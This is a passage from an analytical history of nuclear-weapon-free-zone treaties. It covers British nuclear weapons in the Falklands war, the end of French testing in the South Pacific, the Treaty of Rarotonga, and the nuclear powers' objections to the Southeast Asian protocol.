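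OPANAL has prepared memorandums recommending changes to each declaration, but it has sent no ultimatum. The memorandums use guidelines on reservations from the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Ahead of the 2026 NPT review conference, OPANAL's members also submitted a working paper that proposed a road map for discussing the declarations with the nuclear powers. Brazil asks the powers to make the declarations compatible with the zone's spirit, which is less than the withdrawal Argentina demands.

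The four declarations were still in place in May 2025. In its summary of views for the same study, France supports dialogue to strengthen assurances and to understand each side's "respective security interests", but does not mention withdrawing a declaration. A government that never expects to use an exception can still want to keep it, because giving it up in Latin America would lead states in other zones to ask for the same.

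### Nuclear weapons in the Falklands war

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain sent a naval force to retake them. Some of the ships routinely carried nuclear depth bombs for use against Soviet submarines, and they left in such a hurry that nobody unloaded the bombs first.

This alarmed officials in London almost at once. In a Defence Ministry minute of 6 April, which Declassified UK found in the National Archives, an official wrote of "huge concern" that the enemy might sink or damage a weapon and the public might find out. The Foreign Office asked for the weapons to be taken off the ships. The navy refused, arguing that its ships would need them if the Soviet Union became involved. In *Operation Corporate*, a private secretary's note from about 7 April, Webb wrote that the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, firmly backed unloading, while the defence secretary,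 John Nott, wanted to delay the decision.

Unloading the weapons at Ascension Island on the way south would have slowed the fleet and given away the secret. The Ministry of Defence's *Removal of Nuclear Weapons from the Task Group*, a draft paper for ministers, records that the Chiefs of Staff proposed keeping the weapons but gathering them on the two aircraft carriers. By the middle of May, HMS Hermes had 18, HMS Invincible had 12 and a supply ship, Regent, had one. All three ships were inside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands, which had a radius of 200 nautical miles.

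The total of 31 may include two weapons that were not live, which would leave 29 live bombs. In *Falkland Islands*, a letter to the Foreign Office, Cooper, the ministry's top civil servant, included two "surveillance rounds" among the weapons on these ships. These rounds measured wear and contained no nuclear material.

Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, insisted that no ship with nuclear weapons enter the islands' territorial waters, then three miles wide, because doing so might breach the Latin American treaty, according to Lawrence Freedman's official history of the war, cited by Declassified UK. But British troops were going to land from ships anchored well inside that limit. The Ministry of Defence's *Deployment of Nuclear Weapons within the Falklands Task Group*, a minute written before the landing, describes the fleet commander's decision to take depth bombs off two supply ships,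 Fort Austin and Resource, so that the ships could take part in the landing. Hermes was by then "chock full". Lewin later told Nott, in *Disembarrassment of Corporate Ships*, that the weapons on Hermes would move to Resource by the following night, and the navy then took them home.

For 21 years Britain would neither confirm nor deny any of this, until the ministry admitted in December 2003 that the fleet had carried the weapons. The Irish Times' *British Falklands War ships had nuclear weapons* quotes a spokesman saying they were on board when the force "sailed south" but never entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or any South American country. The statement seems to have been accurate, but it did not mention that about 30 nuclear weapons had spent part of May in a war zone. The ministry did not give the number, which became public only with the archive file.

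### Argentina's charge

During and after the Falklands War, Argentina accused Britain of bringing nuclear weapons into the zone, perhaps intending to use them, and of breaking the treaty by using nuclear-powered submarines in combat there. One of these submarines, HMS Conqueror, had sunk the cruiser General Belgrano with conventional torpedoes.

OPANAL's first response did not help Argentina. Three weeks into the war, its secretariat concluded in a memorandum that Britain had brought no nuclear weapons to the theatre. The weapons were then on their way south. Musto could not establish how the secretariat had reached this conclusion, which it had no means of checking.

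The argument came into the open at OPANAL's General Conference in Jamaica in May 1983. Argentina's observer called British conduct a mockery of world opinion. David Edwards, representing Britain, replied, "At least the United Kingdom has obligations", and said Argentina had not even ratified the treaty. The United States and France supported Britain, while Brazil, Panama and Nicaragua supported Argentina. The Soviet Union said nothing about the war but expressed concern that Argentina, Brazil and Chile might acquire nuclear weapons. The conference took note of Britain's denial and, "with concern", of Argentina's allegations. It also expressed concern about the use of nuclear-powered submarines.

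Whether Britain broke its promises depends on the promise. Protocol II protects only parties to the treaty, and Argentina was not one, so Britain had no obligation to Argentina under it.

Protocol I, which covers outside states' own territories in the zone, did apply. In a written answer in Hansard (1982) a month after the war, Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, accepted that Britain had undertaken not to deploy nuclear weapons in the Falklands, their dependencies, or the surrounding territorial waters and airspace. Beyond those limits, he said, the treaty was not in force in the South Atlantic, because some countries in the region had not ratified it. At the conference the next year, Edwards argued that the area of the fighting was outside the treaty because Argentina was not a full member. This argument was weaker, at least for the islands themselves, because Britain's duty there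 did not depend on Argentina's membership.

Hurd's reading is correct, and under it Britain probably did not breach the protocol. The bombs seem to have stayed more than three miles from land, in waters the treaty did not yet cover, aboard ships in transit. The treaty's drafters had deliberately left the rules on transit unchanged. The charge about submarines is weaker. A reactor releases energy in a controlled way, so it does not meet the treaty's definition of a weapon. OPANAL's secretary-general agreed, though he thought that using the submarines in war went against the treaty's philosophy. Argentina might be reluctant to press that view, since FAS mentions proposals for nuclear-powered submarines for its own navy.

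The verdict rests on British evidence. No outside inspector could have checked where the bombs were, and the government has withheld several papers from the file, including a note of 11 April that begins "The Chiefs of Staff believe". Argentina's foreign minister, Santiago Cafiero, raised the new figures in 2022. MercoPress (2022) quotes him as saying that the 31 weapons were 65 per cent of Britain's stock of nuclear depth bombs. His ministry also wanted assurance that no weapon was left in a sunken ship or on the seabed, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Argentina pressures UK over deployment of nuclear weapons in Malvinas conflict*.

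That last worry was reasonable. When an Argentine missile fatally damaged HMS Sheffield in May 1982, the Foreign Office's top official wrote that he was relieved the ship had not been carrying even an inert round. Defence officials had estimated that a damaged live weapon could not explode like an atomic bomb but might cause up to 50 additional deaths from cancer. A country can comply with the letter of the protocol and still expose a region to the kind of danger its governments had hoped to exclude.

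### American ships and Puerto Rico

Two complaints that Nicaragua made against the United States at OPANAL's 1985 conference show how much the legality of deploying a nuclear weapon depends on its location. Nicaragua accused the United States of stationing nuclear weapons in Puerto Rico and of sending nuclear-armed ships near the Nicaraguan coast to intimidate its government. Stationing weapons in Puerto Rico would have clearly breached Protocol I, which by then bound the United States. Sending the ships would have been lawful as long as they stayed on the high seas and made no nuclear threat. Nicaragua could not prove either accusation because of American secrecy.

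In light of disputes like these, Brazil sensibly told the 1987 conference that the obligations were unequal because no procedure existed for verifying the nuclear powers' compliance. Inspectors visit Brazilian and Argentine plants but not American bases in Puerto Rico or British warships. Musto reports that in 1985 Brazil, Mexico and others had already won a resolution asking OPANAL's Council to study the problem.

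Most of the problem went away for other reasons. In 1991 and 1992, as the Cold War ended, the United States and Britain took nuclear weapons off their surface ships because they no longer expected a naval war with the Soviet Union.

### What the powers gave up

Basing rights were the clearest thing the powers gave up. The United States can no longer lawfully keep nuclear weapons in Puerto Rico, nor Britain in the Falklands, and no power can place them in a member state without helping it to break the treaty. This concession has some value, particularly in the case of the United States, which had large naval facilities in Puerto Rico and a long-standing interest in hunting submarines in the Atlantic. It is less clear that Britain would ever have wanted a nuclear base in the South Atlantic.

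The nuclear powers did not give up moving nuclear weapons through the region, and they gave up very little by promising in Protocol II not to attack it with them. The Falklands war is poor evidence that this promise works. Britain had no plan to use nuclear weapons, but the promise did not cover Argentina, so something else held Britain back. Historians who have searched the records have found no sign that ministers considered using them, although Michael Quinlan, formerly the Defence Ministry's top civil servant, recalled Thatcher telling him later that she would have considered it if British forces had faced defeat.

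The Soviet promise may have been the exception. If Rodriguez is right that Soviet planners had targeted Mexican cities, Moscow promised in 1979 not to do something it had prepared to do. Soviet target lists from before and after 1979 would show whether the promise changed the plans, but historians do not have them.

The evidence that Protocol I changed British conduct is better. In 2010 a ministry spokesman said the navy had moved the bombs between ships "for safety reasons and to meet our obligations under the Treaty of Tlatelolco", according to a Daily Mail report reproduced in Belgrano Inquiry's *BRITISH USE OF NUCLEAR WEAPONS*. But ships close to shore were the most likely to come under air attack, so a careful admiral would have wanted the bombs off them for safety even without the treaty. To show that the protocol itself restrained Britain, a historian would need to find a case where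 safety and the treaty required different decisions. For example, the navy could have asked to bring an armed ship within three miles of shore because moving its bombs was more dangerous, and ministers could have refused solely because of the treaty.

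## How French nuclear testing in the South Pacific ended

The Falklands war was an easy test of the Latin American zone because Britain had little use for nuclear weapons in the South Atlantic. The dispute over French testing in the South Pacific was a much harder test. France's neighbours objected to its nuclear tests on two Polynesian atolls for thirty years, until France stopped in January 1996. Their opposition probably helped to push the tests underground and may have shortened the last series, but there is little sign that it made France give up anything it still thought it needed.

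*Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026), a French Senate summary of a bill to compensate victims, acknowledges that without the tests France would probably not have acquired its nuclear deterrent under the same conditions.

### 193 experiments on two atolls

France carried out its first 17 nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara, four in the atmosphere and 13 underground. Algeria became independent in July 1962, and later that month France's defence council decided to build a new test centre in French Polynesia. It chose Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls about halfway between Australia and South America. The nearest inhabited land, Tureia, is about 130 kilometres away.

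The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (1998) gives the fullest count of France's nuclear tests in the South Pacific between July 1966 and January 1996.

| Type | Mururoa | Fangataufa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1966–1974 | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Underground nuclear tests, 1975–1996 | 127 | 10 | 137 |
| Atmospheric safety trials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
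| Underground safety trials | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All experiments | 179 | 14 | 193 |

In a safety trial, engineers simulated an accident by destroying a weapon's core with conventional explosives, releasing little or no nuclear energy. The Sénat includes these trials in its totals of 46 atmospheric and 147 underground tests.

French crews hung most of the atmospheric devices from balloons, high enough to keep the fireball off the water and reduce local fallout. They set off four others on barges in the lagoons, and these left most of the radioactive material that people on the atolls could still come into contact with. The largest explosion, in 1968, had a force of 2.6 megatonnes, more than 150 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. For the underground tests, crews drilled shafts into the volcanic rock beneath the coral, to depths of roughly 500 to 1,100 metres. The explosions melted the surrounding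 rock, which trapped much of the radioactive material as it cooled.

### The World Court and the frigates

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not join that treaty, so Australia and New Zealand had to find another legal argument. On 9 May 1973 each sued France at the International Court of Justice. Fiji, which had been independent for less than three years, asked to join the cases a week later.

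Australia complained in court that French fallout was landing on its territory. France said the amounts were negligible and posed no danger to health, but it refused to argue the case. It wrote to the judges that they were "manifestly not competent" to hear it, asked them to remove it from their list, and sent nobody to the hearings.

On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France still carried out one series of tests in July and August 1973 and another from June to September 1974. Australia reported fallout from both and told the court that France had committed "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order, according to the court's judgment in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974).

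Six days after the interim order, New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, sent the frigate HMNZS Otago to the test zone with a cabinet minister, Fraser Colman, on board. The crew watched the first explosion of the season on 21 July, and a second frigate, HMNZS Canterbury, then took over. The ships stayed outside French territorial waters and could not have prevented a test. Kirk wanted witnesses who would attract the attention of the world's press, and he succeeded. In August, French commandos boarded a protest yacht, Greenpeace III, and beat its skipper, David McTaggart. The attack, which a crew member photographed, helped the protesters' cause.

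France began to shift its position in 1974. On 8 June, less than three weeks after Valéry Giscard d'Estaing won the presidency, his office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the International Court of Justice in July that this was not a firm promise.

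French leaders went further once the hearings were over. Giscard said at a press conference on 25 July that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had not added the qualifier "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

The International Court of Justice decided that these statements had created a legal obligation. It reasoned that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound, even without a treaty and even if no other state accepts the declaration or offers anything in return. Other governments may rely on such a declaration, and good faith requires the state to keep to it, as with a treaty. A president speaks for France in its foreign relations, so Giscard's statements counted as acts of the French state, and France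 could not arbitrarily change its mind. The court then held, by nine votes to six, that Australia already had what it wanted and there was nothing left to decide. It ruled the same way on New Zealand's claim.

The judges' reasoning was creative. France had always insisted that international law did not require it to stop, and its ministers had talked about their plans rather than their duties. The judges said that courts should read a state's statements narrowly when they limit its freedom, but they read the French statements rather broadly. Murphy had told the Australian Senate in September that France had given Australia nothing that protected it legally. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had asked for a ruling on whether the tests were legal, and that the majority had rewritten the claim to avoid giving one.

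The majority may have had good reason to avoid ruling on whether the tests were lawful. Thomas Franck, an American legal scholar, suggested in *Word Made Law* (1975) that France and China, the two powers still testing in the atmosphere, might well have ignored an unfavourable decision. He also thought that Australia and New Zealand could have lost, because the judges might have found that the 1963 treaty created no rule for states outside it, or that nobody could trace a measurable injury to French tests alone. Instead, the two countries got a binding promise that France was already prepared to keep.

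### Why the tests moved underground

France kept its promise and never tested in the atmosphere again. It is less clear that the lawsuit or the frigates led France to make that promise. On 2 May 1973 a French minister told parliament that the government would not cancel or change its testing programme, whatever Australia and others said. Thirteen months later France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In the intervening months it had faced the lawsuit and the naval protest and elected a new president, but it had also gathered another season of test results.

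France said in its June 1974 communiqué that it was moving its tests underground because of the stage its weapons programme had reached. This technical explanation is believable, because France had by then tested its hydrogen bomb at full force, which would have been much harder to do under an atoll. The first underground test took place at Fangataufa on 5 June 1975, barely a year after the announcement, so engineers had probably begun planning it well before Giscard took office.

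France had known how to test underground since 1961, when it began doing so in the Sahara. It returned to atmospheric testing in Polynesia, presumably because balloons were quicker and cheaper than shafts. Foreign protest gave it a reason to accept the extra cost and trouble of testing underground. Most likely, technical progress made the move underground possible and foreign pressure made it happen sooner, though nobody without access to the French archives can say how much sooner.

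Moving the tests underground helped islanders downwind a good deal, but it did not reduce the number of tests. France held about five nuclear tests a year in the years when it tested in the atmosphere, and nearly eight a year underground from 1975 to 1991. France had promised to stop only atmospheric tests, because Australia and New Zealand had sued over those.

### The Rainbow Warrior

On 10 July 1985, agents of the French foreign intelligence service sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour with two bombs, killing the photographer Fernando Pereira. The ship had been preparing to lead a protest fleet to Mururoa.

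New Zealand police quickly arrested two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. France at first denied any part in the attack. In September its defence minister, Charles Hernu, resigned, and the prime minister, Laurent Fabius, admitted that French agents had acted under orders.

Although New Zealand had caught France committing a crime on its soil, it had to bargain because it depended on selling butter to Britain, and France could obstruct those sales through the European Community. The two governments asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to settle the matter. In July 1986 he ruled that France must apologise, pay seven million US dollars and stop opposing the butter trade. In return, New Zealand handed over the two agents, who were supposed to spend three years on a French military atoll, but France took them home early.

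The bombing embarrassed the French government badly, but it had no visible effect on the testing programme. France carried out 25 underground tests and safety trials from 1983 to 1985, and 24 in the next three years.

### What the Treaty of Rarotonga says

South Pacific governments opened their own nuclear-free-zone treaty for signature at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands on 6 August 1985, less than four weeks after the bombing. The date was the fortieth anniversary of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. New Zealand had proposed a zone in the 1970s, but this treaty grew out of a 1983 proposal by Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke.

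The treaty avoided the trouble that Latin America had with entry into force because it needed only eight ratifications, from any members of the South Pacific Forum (now the Pacific Islands Forum). Australia supplied the eighth on 11 December 1986.

The zone stretches from Australia's west coast to the edge of the Latin American zone, and from the equator, with some projections to the north, down to the Antarctic Treaty area. Members renounce nuclear explosive devices, including those for peaceful explosions, both inside and outside the zone, so the argument that divided Brazil and Mexico could not arise. They must also prevent anyone from stationing such devices on their territory. In the text published by the IAEA, article 6 requires each member to prevent testing in its territory and not "to assist or encourage" testing by any state. Article 7 forbids members to dump radioactive waste at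 sea anywhere in the zone, which is why the treaty's official name refers to a "nuclear free" zone rather than a nuclear-weapon-free one.

The treaty did not bind France, the only government testing nuclear weapons in the region, because France could not join it. No member was planning to test a bomb. The drafters dealt with outside powers in three protocols, which they completed at Suva, Fiji, in August 1986.

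Protocol 1 is for France, Britain and the United States, which have territories in the zone. Article 1 of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Protocol 1 to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1986) requires each state that joins to apply the treaty's safeguards and its bans on making, stationing and testing nuclear explosives in those territories. France's territories in the zone are French Polynesia, New Caledonia, and Wallis and Futuna.

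Under Protocol 2, all five nuclear-weapon states would make much the same promises as under Latin America's Protocol II. In the version in China Daily's *Protocol 2 to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1986), the promise not to attack also applies to territories covered by Protocol 1.

A state that joins Protocol 3 of the *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* promises not to test a nuclear device "anywhere within" the zone, which includes open sea as well as land. The Latin American treaty has no equivalent protocol. All five nuclear powers could sign Protocol 3, but it was widely understood to be meant for France.

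The Soviet Union and China signed Protocols 2 and 3 within a few months of their opening in December 1986, and both ratified in 1988. The Soviet Union attached conditions to its promise, as it had in Latin America. Signing was easy for both countries because neither had territory in the zone or tested there, and it embarrassed the West. France, Britain and the United States refused to sign.

### What Australia kept out

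Article 5 bans the stationing of nuclear weapons but lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may carry them. The treaty also does not cover missiles unless the warhead is an inseparable part of them, and it does not ban bases that help an ally fight a nuclear war. Australia therefore did not have to change anything about American port visits or the base at Pine Gap.

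Critics of the treaty thought Hawke's government had offered its voters and neighbours a mild treaty aimed at France so that they would not demand a stricter one aimed at the United States. Michael Hamel-Green, an Australian researcher, argued in *The South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1990) that the treaty's omissions protected American military interests in the region. Vanuatu wanted a much stronger text and refused to sign for ten years.

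The criticism is largely right about Australia's motives, but the treaty was not unusually weak. The Latin American governments had also left transit out of their treaty, and article 5 allowed New Zealand to ban nuclear ships. Australia, and perhaps Fiji, would probably have refused to join a treaty that required every member to ban them.

Australia's caution produced a poor return, though. In Latin America, the United States ratified the no-attack promise four years after the treaty opened for signature. In the South Pacific it would not even sign until 1996, despite a text that Australia had written with American navy visits in mind. And in 1986, the year the treaty took effect, Hawke's government ended its ban on selling uranium to France, which sat badly with a promise not to encourage anyone's testing. (The government could answer that the uranium was for power stations.)

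### New Zealand's port ban

New Zealand went further than the treaty required. David Lange's Labour Party won the election of July 1984 on a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. In early 1985 the United States asked to send USS Buchanan, an ageing, conventionally powered destroyer. The ship could carry nuclear depth charges, and the United States had a standard policy of neither confirming nor denying whether any were on board. Lange's government refused the visit.

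The Reagan administration cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand and shared less intelligence with it, then suspended its defence commitment to the country in August 1986. It worried less about New Zealand's harbours than about Australia, Japan or a European ally copying the ban. It did not impose trade sanctions, and New Zealand continued to cooperate with Australia on defence.

New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987. The prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship carries no nuclear explosives, and nuclear-powered ships may not enter. The government can therefore judge for itself without asking the United States to reveal what its ships carry. That judgement became easier after the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s. In November 2016, the destroyer USS Sampson made the first American naval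 visit in more than thirty years.

New Zealand's refusal of port access is the region's clearest case of a small state turning down a nuclear power. New Zealand could refuse because it owned the ports. It lost its place in the alliance as a result, which the public was evidently willing to accept, since later governments of both main parties kept the law. France owned Mururoa, so the countries protesting against its tests had nothing comparable to withhold.

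### The moratorium and the last six tests

The French government suspended testing in April 1992. The Soviet Union had announced a pause six months earlier, and the US Congress imposed one that autumn. French environmental parties had just done well in regional elections. President François Mitterrand also brought France into the NPT that year and ratified Protocol I of the Latin American treaty. The suspension was therefore part of a general change in French nuclear policy at the end of the Cold War that extended beyond the South Pacific.

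French weapons scientists thought they still needed to test. A December 1993 parliamentary report by René Galy-Dejean concluded that France would need more tests before it could replace them with computer simulation. But Mitterrand kept the suspension in place until he left office.

On 13 June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would hold eight more tests between September and May 1996. He said they would confirm the reliability of French weapons and supply data for simulation, and that France would then sign the comprehensive test-ban treaty being negotiated in Geneva. A month earlier, the nuclear-weapon states had agreed at an NPT conference to use "utmost restraint" in testing until that treaty was ready.

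The reaction was far larger than in 1973. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. After the first explosion, on 5 September, rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport terminal. The South Pacific Forum suspended its formal dialogue with France. Polls showed that most French people also opposed the tests.

New Zealand also went back to the World Court, whose 1974 judgments allowed the cases to be reopened if anything undermined their basis. On 22 September 1995 the judges refused by twelve votes to three, because the original ruling dealt with atmospheric tests and the new tests were underground. On the same day, IAEA member states called on governments to monitor old test sites scrupulously.

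In November, ten of France's fourteen partners in the European Union voted for a UN committee resolution that strongly deplored all current nuclear testing, China's as well as France's. Chirac was angry enough to cancel meetings with the Italian and Belgian prime ministers. The General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution in December by 85 votes to 18, with 43 abstentions.

France carried out the sixth test of its final series at Fangataufa on 27 January 1996. Two days later President Jacques Chirac announced a permanent end to testing, two tests short of the planned eight and about four months early. On 25 March France, Britain and the United States signed all three protocols to the Treaty of Rarotonga in Suva. France ratified them that September and Britain a year later.

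France also let outside scientists examine the site. According to the IAEA's *Radiological Situation at the Atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa*, France requested a study of the remaining radiation before the last test series ended. French authorities did not restrict the scientists' sampling, but they did not provide details of individual devices, so the team had to estimate the force of each explosion from earthquake records, mostly from New Zealand. The study assessed present and future risks and did not determine how much radiation islanders had received during atmospheric testing. A 2010 French law, which the National Assembly voted to widen in January 2026, provides compensation for some of the harm from that exposure.

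### Why France stopped

The protests of 1995 cannot explain why France ended testing, because Chirac had already promised to end it when he announced the series. At most, they explain why France stopped early, after six tests instead of eight. That would still be an achievement for countries with so little power over France, but Chirac's scientists may have had enough data by then. France said it stopped because it had enough data, but any government would have said so even if the protests were the real reason.

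The end of the Cold War explains France's 1992 pause in testing better than it explains the end of testing in 1996. With the Soviet threat gone, France could safely stop designing new weapons for a while. But France resumed testing in 1995, after the Cold War had ended, so the end of the Cold War cannot have removed its wish to test.

Of the explanations for why France stopped testing, simulation and the coming test ban fit the timing best. France wanted to finish checking the TN-75, a new submarine warhead, and to collect measurements for its computer models. It had to do both before the test-ban treaty ruled out further tests, and negotiators hoped to complete the treaty in 1996. A government in that position would hold one short, final series and then sign, as France did in September 1996. The other nuclear-weapon states were stopping too. Britain had not tested since 1991 or the United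 States since 1992, and China held its last test in July 1996.

Regional pressure still played a part, because Pacific governments were among the many that helped set the test ban deadline France was hurrying to finish testing before. States without nuclear weapons had demanded a test ban treaty for decades, and in 1995 they obtained a target date of 1996 in return for extending the NPT indefinitely. In August 1995, with the protests at their height, France came out in favour of banning even the smallest explosions, which it had earlier resisted. When India blocked the finished text in Geneva the following year, Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

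The Treaty of Rarotonga influenced the decision least. France ignored Protocol 3 for ten years and signed it only when it had no more tests to run. But the signature has some value now, because Protocol 3 is binding on France while the comprehensive test ban is still not in force. A future president who wanted to resume testing at Mururoa would first have to withdraw from the protocol.

### What French records could settle

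The minutes of France's defence council and the orders for drilling at Fangataufa would be the most useful documents for establishing why France ended atmospheric testing in 1974. If the government ordered the shafts before Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973, the lawsuit did not cause the move underground. It probably did if engineers asked for another atmospheric season in 1975 and ministers refused because of the protests.

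To explain why testing ended in 1996, historians would need the original list of eight tests, with the purpose of each, and the scientists' advice to Chirac that autumn. If the scientists said before the first explosion that six tests might be enough, that would favour the technical explanation. If they asked for the last two tests and Chirac refused on diplomatic grounds, that would be strong evidence that the protests worked. Memoirs are less useful, since a president has good reason to deny that foreigners influenced him.

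Such papers can take a long time to appear. In 2005 Le Monde published an account by Pierre Lacoste, who had run the intelligence service in 1985, saying that Mitterrand had personally approved the operation against the Rainbow Warrior. French law also permanently closes files that might help someone build a bomb. Disclose's *Toxic* reports that a parliamentary inquiry in June 2025 condemned the state's secrecy about contamination since the 1960s. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* records that the inquiry's witnesses included Vincenzo Salvetti, a former head of the military applications directorate, which designs France's warheads. But the inquiry examined the harm the tests did and the compensation victims should receive. An inquiry into the decisions to stop testing would need different files.

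### The zone today

The United States signed the protocols in 1996 but has never ratified them. President Obama sent them to the Senate in 2011, but the Senate has not voted on them. The United States is therefore the only one of the five powers without a fully binding promise not to attack the zone's members with nuclear weapons. Such an attack is unlikely, since several members are friends of the United States and one is a close ally, but the failure to ratify makes it awkward for Washington to criticise others over the treaty.

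The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in March 2025 but had not ratified it by June 2026. The country lies north of the treaty's original zone, which would expand to include it upon ratification. Ratification would not end American missile tests at Kwajalein atoll, because the treaty does not cover missiles without nuclear warheads.

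The region's governments now argue mostly about Australia's plan to acquire submarines with nuclear reactors and conventional weapons under AUKUS, a 2021 agreement with Britain and the United States. The submarines do not breach the treaty because a reactor is not an explosive device. HMS Conqueror did not breach the Latin American treaty for the same reason.

Many Pacific islanders care about more than explosive devices. The Pacific Islands Forum, which administers the treaty, ties it to the legacy of testing and to environmental harm that crosses borders, according to consultations with officials from all the zones reported in *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026). Kiribati's president, Taneti Maamau, complained in 2021 that Australia had not consulted its neighbours, whose people remembered the tests. New Zealand has said that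 its 1987 law will keep the submarines out of its waters. Australia can fairly reply that it is obeying the treaty as written, but it wrote much of the text, and that reply is unlikely to satisfy neighbours who wanted a stronger treaty.

Visits by American forces raise a harder legal question. American and British submarines are due to begin rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027, and American B-52 and B-2 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, already operate from the north of the country. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said in 2023 that her government understands and respects the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. The visiting submarines carry only conventional weapons for now, but the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for the same class, for use in the 2030s.

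Article 5 permits visits and forbids stationing, but the treaty does not say how long a visit may last. A bomber that lands for a week's exercise is plainly visiting. If the United States rotated nuclear-armed aircraft or submarines through Australia so that some were always there, the region would have the permanent presence that the ban on stationing was meant to prevent, even though no single craft had stayed. Australia says it will not allow stationing, but it cannot show its neighbours that it is keeping that promise as long as it doesn't ask what visiting craft carry.

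## Why the powers hold out on Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed the South Pacific protocols. Southeast Asia's protocol opened for signature in December 1995, and 31 years later none of the five has signed it. The African and Central Asian protocols lack only ratification by the United States.

The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* records whether each power has signed or ratified the protocols. The table covers those in which a power promises not to attack a zone's members with nuclear weapons. It gives the year each power ratified or, if it has only signed, the year it signed.

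| Zone | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America (Tlatelolco) | Ratified 1974 | Ratified 1974 | Ratified 1979 | Ratified 1969 | Ratified 1971 |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1997 | Signed 1996 |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | Ratified 1997 | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 2011 | Ratified 2001 | Signed 1996 |
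| Central Asia | Ratified 2015 | Ratified 2014 | Ratified 2015 | Ratified 2015 | Signed 2014 |

The nuclear powers have made 17 of a possible 25 ratifications. Five of the eight missing ratifications are for the Southeast Asian zone, and the other three are for protocols that the United States has signed but the Senate has never approved.

### A submarine 100 miles offshore

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) called for a "zone of peace, freedom and neutrality" in 1971, when the United States had large bases in the Philippines. The Soviet navy later moved into Cam Ranh Bay in Vietnam. According to NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, ASEAN put off a formal proposal for a nuclear-free zone until the mid-1980s because of the political climate, then spent a decade drafting the treaty. American forces had left the Philippines by the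 time ten states signed it in Bangkok on 15 December 1995.

Most of the Treaty of Bangkok resembles the earlier zone treaties, including the provision that lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft. A member that doubts another member's compliance can ask for a fact-finding mission.

The Southeast Asian treaty differs in how much sea it covers, because its zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. An exclusive economic zone reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and within it a country controls fishing and seabed resources but cannot stop foreign ships from passing. In Latin America, the powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. The Southeast Asian protocol would also require them to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, whatever the target.

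A submarine carrying nuclear missiles 100 nautical miles off Vietnam's coast is outside the country's territorial sea, which ends at 12 nautical miles, but inside its economic zone. Under the law of the sea, it may sail there submerged without asking permission. The treaty doesn't change that or require Vietnam to stop the submarine, because article 2 preserves freedom of navigation and the ban on stationing applies only to members' territory, including the territorial sea.

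Suppose a missile submarine inside the Southeast Asian zone is ordered to fire at a target in North Korea, which is outside the zone. A promise worded like the Latin American one would not forbid the launch. The Southeast Asian promise probably would, because the missile would be fired from inside the zone. One could argue that a weapon is used where it explodes, but the powers read the text as covering launches as well, and that is one of their main objections to it. A missile submarine on patrol is also a constant threat to fire, so on a strict reading its government might be breaking the promise just by keeping it there, even though the treaty protects the submarine's right to sail.

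An American submarine captain could comply with the restriction by leaving the zone. The Trident missile has a range of more than 7,000 kilometres, and a submarine can hide better in the open Pacific than in the South China Sea. The restriction would be more awkward for China, which keeps missile submarines on Hainan island, at the northern edge of that sea.

For the United States and France, the legal precedent probably matters more than being able to fire missiles from the region. Both navies depend on the principle that a coastal state's rights in its economic zone cover fish and oil, not foreign warships. China and several other countries already try to restrict foreign military activity in their own zones. If the Western powers accepted a nuclear rule for Southeast Asia's economic zones, other coastal states could ask for one too, and more than a third of the world's ocean lies in some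 country's economic zone. This is the powers' best argument, and it would apply even if they did not want to fire missiles from the region.

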